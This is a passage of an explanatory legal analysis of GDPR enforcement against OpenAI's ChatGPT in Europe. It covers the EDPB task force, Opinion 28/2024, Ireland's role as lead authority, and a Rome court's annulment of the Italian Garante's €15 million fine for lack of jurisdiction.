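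The task force was also cautious about the right to correction. It said it was "imperative" that people can exercise their rights easily, and noted that OpenAI steers them from correction to deletion when correction is technically unfeasible. It asked OpenAI to keep improving its procedures but did not decide whether deletion is an adequate substitute, although the GDPR treats the two as separate rights. Deletion may be a poor remedy for a doctor or a politician who wants one error corrected but still wants to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

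The annex to the task force's report is a five-page questionnaire that several authorities had sent to OpenAI so that they would have answers to the same questions. William Fry suggests that other companies use it as a checklist, and it may be the most practical thing the task force produced.

### A report without a verdict on scraping

The task force did not decide whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful. *AI development raises question of legal basis*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the task force gave no definitive answer on legal basis but left legitimate interest open. The IAPP also points out that the task force did not distinguish public data from private data, or first-party data from third-party data. That is a weakness, because those distinctions can decide the balancing step of the legitimate-interest test. Some press coverage went well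 beyond the report's text. Verdict, for example, reported that OpenAI's scraping still did not comply with EU rules.

The authorities had a good reason to leave the question of scraping open in May 2024. Their investigations were still under way, and a joint ruling would have prejudged cases that the task force had no power to decide. 5 Essex Chambers saw some value in the result, because the authorities had described a way for AI companies to operate lawfully instead of declaring that scraping had no legal basis. The argument for waiting now looks weaker, though, because it depended on the national cases producing answers.

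### The other national cases

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) surveys the investigations opened in spring 2023. Spain's authority and those of several German states each began one. France's authority received at least five complaints. Poland's acted on a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details.

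The Vienna-based privacy group noyb brought complaints about the same failing. In April 2024 it complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. In March 2025 it filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. Both complaints raise the legal question of whether OpenAI must correct a false statement that its model generates about a person.

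By March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, an official from another country said on a call shortly after the Italian fine that that country's decision was ready and would appear very soon. It had not appeared more than a year later.

OpenAI's move to Ireland in February 2024 probably explains part of this. In a footnote, the task force said authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the new lead authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum suspects that several investigations were absorbed or frozen as a result. Training and false outputs continued after the move, so the rule covered them. The Garante kept the infringements it considered finished and sent the Irish authority the two hardest questions in its file, on legitimate interest and accuracy.

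### Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's Data Protection Commission was dealing with other companies that wanted to train on Europeans' data. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using posts to train the chatbot Grok. On 4 September it asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, saying that the national authorities had no harmonised position. The EDPB had set up the task force almost seventeen months earlier, partly to identify issues for a common approach.

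The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, six weeks after the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI. The board had at most fourteen weeks to prepare it, which may be one reason so much of the opinion leaves authorities to assess matters case by case.

The Irish authority first asked whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR does not apply to the model. A language model consists of numbers, but users can sometimes make one reproduce passages from its training text. The EDPB therefore set two conditions for calling a model anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or accidentally. Both assessments must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A chatbot that can give a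 living politician's career history without consulting outside sources would seem to fail the second condition.

The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for both developing and running a model, if the company passes the three steps. It was stricter than the task force about safeguards in one respect, since it does not count measures that the GDPR already requires as mitigation. For example, publishing a mandatory privacy notice does not help a company in the balancing test.

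The last question was what happens to a model after unlawful training, and the EDPB distinguished three situations.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the company that trained it also runs it | Authorities decide case by case whether the original fault makes later use unlawful |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | The second company must have made an appropriate check that the training was lawful |
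| The developer has made the model anonymous | The original fault should not affect later use |

OpenAI trains and runs its own models, so if they retain personal data, OpenAI falls under the least definite rule. The rule for companies that build products on someone else's model could matter more in practice. They have to consider, among other things, whether an authority or court has found an infringement in the training, so a ruling against a developer could also affect its customers. The treatment of anonymous models is generous, because a company could break the law in training, anonymise the model and keep the benefit, although an authority could still penalise it for the training.

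In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues reported that organisations welcomed the confirmation about legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical solutions. They judged that "we are partway there". In February 2025 the EDPB extended the task force's remit from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general and announced a quick response team for urgent cases.

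### Ireland and the GDPR in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nearly three years after Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission appears to have published no decision on OpenAI's training and announced no formal inquiry into the company. The Data Protection Commission works mostly by supervision, questioning companies about their plans and pressing them to make changes. Its September 2026 review of that work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, covers 2021 to 2025 and has chapters on legal basis, the right to object and children.

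On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. The Commission declared such training "not compliant with the GDPR" and obtained commitments that it would not happen. It named no company, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them. The statement is far blunter than anything the task force wrote about scraping, perhaps because the balancing step is easy when the data are private messages.

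Legislators may settle part of the scraping question first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Their text includes a new GDPR article that would expressly allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Companies already rely on that basis, but its use is legally disputed. Because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test, a company would apparently still have to show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The governments also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating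 stance*).

noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the governments' text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates massive loopholes. Other campaigners see a blanket permission for AI training, and the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October, as Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported. The Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the governments, and until they agree the present GDPR continues to apply.

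## The €15 million fine and why a Rome court annulled it

On 26 January 2024, nine months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante formally charged OpenAI with violating the GDPR. Twenty days later the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and became the company's lead authority, but the Garante continued its own case. OpenAI sent a written defence on 11 March and appeared at a hearing on 11 April. On 2 November the Garante's board adopted decision no. 755, which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante announced the decision on 20 December.

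The board judged OpenAI's conduct as it stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the original order, so the notices, forms and age gate that OpenAI added the following month could reduce the fine but not cancel a violation. The only exception is the finding about the 2023 information campaign, which concerns a later date, 15 May 2023.

### What the board found

OpenAI did report the data breach of 20 March 2023 on time, but to the wrong authority, which was a fairly minor fault. Article 33 of the GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to notify the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March and included a count of the people affected in each country. In its defence, OpenAI said it was about to open an Irish subsidiary and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the report. The Garante replied, correctly,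 that a company with no EU establishment must notify the authority of every country whose residents the breach affects. OpenAI did not incorporate the Irish subsidiary until 24 March, the day after it sent the notification.

The finding on legal basis concerned missing evidence, since OpenAI's oldest document on the question dated from after the launch. OpenAI sent the Garante an undated copy of its legitimate interest assessment in November 2023, only after the authority had asked for more information. OpenAI argued that it had collected the training data before it offered any service in Europe, when the GDPR did not apply to it. It also said that the privacy notice in force at launch already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. The board answered that the GDPR applied from the day of the launch and that nothing in the file proved OpenAI had formally chosen a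 basis by then.

The Cross-Border Data Forum summarises this finding as training "without an adequate legal basis". That goes further than the board did, because the board left the question of whether the legal basis was adequate to Ireland.

On transparency, the worst failing was that OpenAI did not inform people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed to its years of published research, but the board noted that this conflicted with another of its defences, that it was a research organisation surprised by ChatGPT's success, because ordinary people were very unlikely to have read papers in such a specialised field. OpenAI also conceded that non-users could not opt out of training until the Garante intervened.

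This finding has the same legal weakness as the 2023 order, because the board again relied on Article 13 rather than Article 14 for data taken from the web. In its appeal, OpenAI invoked the exemption for disproportionate effort in Article 14(5).

The board's reasoning on age checks depended on contract law. OpenAI relied on its contract with each user as the legal basis for providing ChatGPT, and its terms required a parent's permission for users under 18. Because OpenAI did not check users' ages, it could not show that a parent had agreed or that its contract with a teenager was valid. OpenAI objected that neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires age verification, that it limited harmful output for all users, and that it had voluntarily accepted the Garante's conditions on age. The board held that the lack of a common European standard did not excuse having no check at all. That seems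 right for a service whose own rules depended on age, though the board did not specify what kind of check would have been enough in March 2023.

OpenAI's defence of its information campaign was partly an apology. It said it had no marketing department, had only about a month to act, and had misunderstood what the Garante wanted. The board found that OpenAI had disobeyed an order. OpenAI had not agreed the content in advance, and the board thought the campaign was too short and limited to reach the general public, especially people who did not use ChatGPT.

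The board made no finding on ChatGPT's false statements about people. It reasoned that any violation was still going on when Ireland became lead authority, so it sent that charge there. OpenAI had cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest rate of invented answers among the main chatbots.

### How the fine reached €15 million

The board followed EDPB guidelines that start from the type of violation, its seriousness and the company's turnover. It treated the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks as a single course of conduct. Article 83(3) of the GDPR caps the total fine for linked violations at the maximum for the most serious one. The board then set separate amounts for the breach and the campaign.

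| Violation | Seriousness | Fine | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | High | €9,000,000 | €37.9 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the breach | Low | €320,000 | €19.0 million |
| Information campaign | High | €5,680,000 | €37.9 million |

OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was $1.03 billion, or about €948 million, so the limit of 4% of turnover was now higher than the fixed limit of €20 million. Both limits are halved for failing to notify a breach. The €15 million fine was about 1.58% of turnover. In theory, the three maximum fines add up to nearly €95 million.

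The fine was well below the limit, but the amount for the campaign is hard to justify. It was almost 18 times the amount for the breach and made up 38% of the total. The board said this was because OpenAI had disobeyed an order on which ChatGPT's reopening depended. The Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned the proportionality of the whole fine, which was not much less than the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

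The board also had to show that OpenAI was at fault, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent violations. OpenAI said it had never planned a major consumer service and had acted quickly once it had one. The board replied that waiting for a product to succeed before complying with the GDPR was negligent. It called the negligence serious because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT worldwide without even minimal compliance measures. OpenAI added that nobody had complained or tried to exercise their rights between the launch and the order, but this proves little, since people who do not know that a company has their data will not write to it.

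The decision's drafting was less careful than its reasoning on fault. The operative part cites Article 32, on security, although the board's finding concerned Article 33, and it omits the campaign from the list of violations.

### The appeal and the suspended fine

Italian law allowed OpenAI to close the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but OpenAI appealed instead. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists ten grounds of appeal, from the Garante's jurisdiction to the size of the fine.

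Filing the appeal automatically suspended the order to run a new information campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million from a major bank or insurer. The guarantee had to be payable on first demand, which protected the Garante if it won. OpenAI lodged the guarantee on 22 May.

Judge Damiana Colla, sitting alone, annulled decision no. 755 on 18 March 2026 and released the guarantee. She left each side to bear its own costs, partly because the legal questions were new. Her full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

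### Why the Garante lost its power to decide

The judge upheld OpenAI's first ground of appeal, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it adopted the decision. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceeding in January 2024, a few weeks before Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company acquires an EU establishment during a case.

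The EDPB had addressed this in Opinion 8/2019, adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. It concluded that a company that creates an establishment during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop-shop. Any pending proceeding then passes to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. Jurisdiction is fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision.

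The judge treated the opinion as authoritative guidance, although it is not binding legislation. The Garante adopted its final decision more than eight months after Ireland became lead authority. Under the EDPB's rule, the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland in February 2024.

The Garante had relied on the same opinion. In describing the opinion's scope, the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned violations that continue or recur over time. The Garante inferred that only those violations had to move to the new lead authority and that it could keep any that had ended before 15 February 2024. It had classified all five violations it found as having ended before that date.

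The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She took the sentence to be about frequency, since a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long violation than a short one. She also objected that the Garante's test would reverse the normal order of a case, because a court would have to examine the substance of each violation before it knew which authority had the power to do so. The test could also split a single case between two authorities, as it had done here.

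The Garante also argued that the rules in force when a violation occurs should govern it. The judge replied that OpenAI's circumstances had changed, not the rules. She added that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. She found that none of the GDPR's exceptions applied, including those for purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases the lead authority declines to handle.

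Because the judge accepted the first ground, she did not examine the other nine. She decided none of the privacy questions, including whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or had to tell non-users about the training. She also did not rule on the order of 30 March 2023, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* identifies the central question as who had the authority to impose the penalty.

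### The objection that companies can choose their regulator

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga criticised the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?*, published on the European Law Blog in June 2026. In their summary of the article, they argue that the judge took jurisdiction away from Italy without showing that Ireland had gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot act either, no authority can punish OpenAI for its conduct at the launch.

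This is their best argument, but it remains untested. The EDPB wrote that a pending proceeding continues before the new lead authority, which suggests it expected that authority to take over the whole case. Ireland also had some connection with the events, since it had ChatGPT users and OpenAI had reported the breach there. But the EDPB cannot give Ireland a power that the GDPR does not contain. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point, which no other court could do for all member states.

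They are less fair in saying that the judge erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it. She explained at some length why the distinction should not determine jurisdiction, but she did not check whether each of OpenAI's violations was over.

PPC Land infers from the critique that a foreign company could launch in Europe without an establishment, wait to see which authorities opened cases, and then open a subsidiary in the country whose regulator it preferred. Every unfinished case would move there. Ireland is the obvious destination, and PPC Land quotes noyb's complaint that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has announced against large American technology companies have been collected, though appeals are still holding up many of them.

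This tactic would not work with a letterbox company, because the EDPB requires a real and lasting establishment. The timing also gives little evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid Italian jurisdiction. It incorporated the Irish company in March 2023, before the Garante's order, and the privacy policy that took effect on 15 February 2024 was dated 15 December 2023, six weeks before the charges. Whatever OpenAI intended, the rule gives a company under investigation a reason to prolong the case until it has opened a subsidiary.

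The argument for the judgment is legal certainty, because lawyers can dispute for years whether a violation is over, but anyone can check the date of a final decision. In decision no. 755, for example, the board held that the transparency violation was complete on the day ChatGPT launched, but calculated the fine as if the violation had lasted four months.

Other findings were easier to date. The deadline for reporting the breach passed on 23 March 2023, before February 2024, so dating that finding required no theory of continuing violations. A rule that left conduct from before the establishment with the original authorities would have been nearly as easy to apply, although it would still have split some cases. The judge's reading fits the text of Opinion 8/2019 better than the Garante's. But if Christakis and Monga are right about Ireland, the EDPB's rule produces a bad result, and the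 EDPB or the Court of Justice should change the rule.

The Garante said on 19 March 2026 that it could not assess an appeal before seeing the judge's reasons. In June PPC Land wrote that the authority might still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that it has done so.

### AI companies with no EU establishment

The Garante has continued to act against other AI services. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million, two years after its first emergency order against the app. On 30 January 2025 it ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, after the companies told the regulator that they did not operate there and that European law did not apply to them. The Cross-Border Data Forum reported that this ban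 was still in force in March 2026.

In July 2026, almost four months after the Rome judgment, the Garante fined the American company Character Technologies €158,000. Its service, Character.AI, lets users, including minors, chat with invented characters. *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (Radiocor, 2026) reports that the authority found faults in the privacy notice, the protection of minors and the age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks to people's data and in appointing an EU representative. This last duty applies only to companies with no establishment in the EU, so the Garante evidently believes it can still fine such companies.

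The judge's main reasoning supports that view. The transfer to a lead authority happens only once a company has an EU establishment, and she accepted that the Garante had acted lawfully in opening the OpenAI case when the company had none.

A passage near the end of her judgment suggests the opposite. She cited two Court of Cassation rulings, one of which allows the Garante to act against a company based outside the EU if it has a stable organisation in Italy. She noted that OpenAI had none. If a presence in Italy were always necessary, the Garante could not have opened the OpenAI case, and the GDPR's rule for foreign companies that offer services to Europeans would have little force in Italy. The passage therefore seems to be a poorly chosen supporting argument, not a second reason for annulling the fine.

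A company that opens an EU subsidiary later is in a different position. Christakis and Monga use the example of DeepSeek because about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel and it has no lead authority. If DeepSeek gained a recognised establishment a month before one of them issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine, and the other authorities would lose their pending cases too. Character Technologies could not escape its fine this way, because the Garante has already adopted a final decision.
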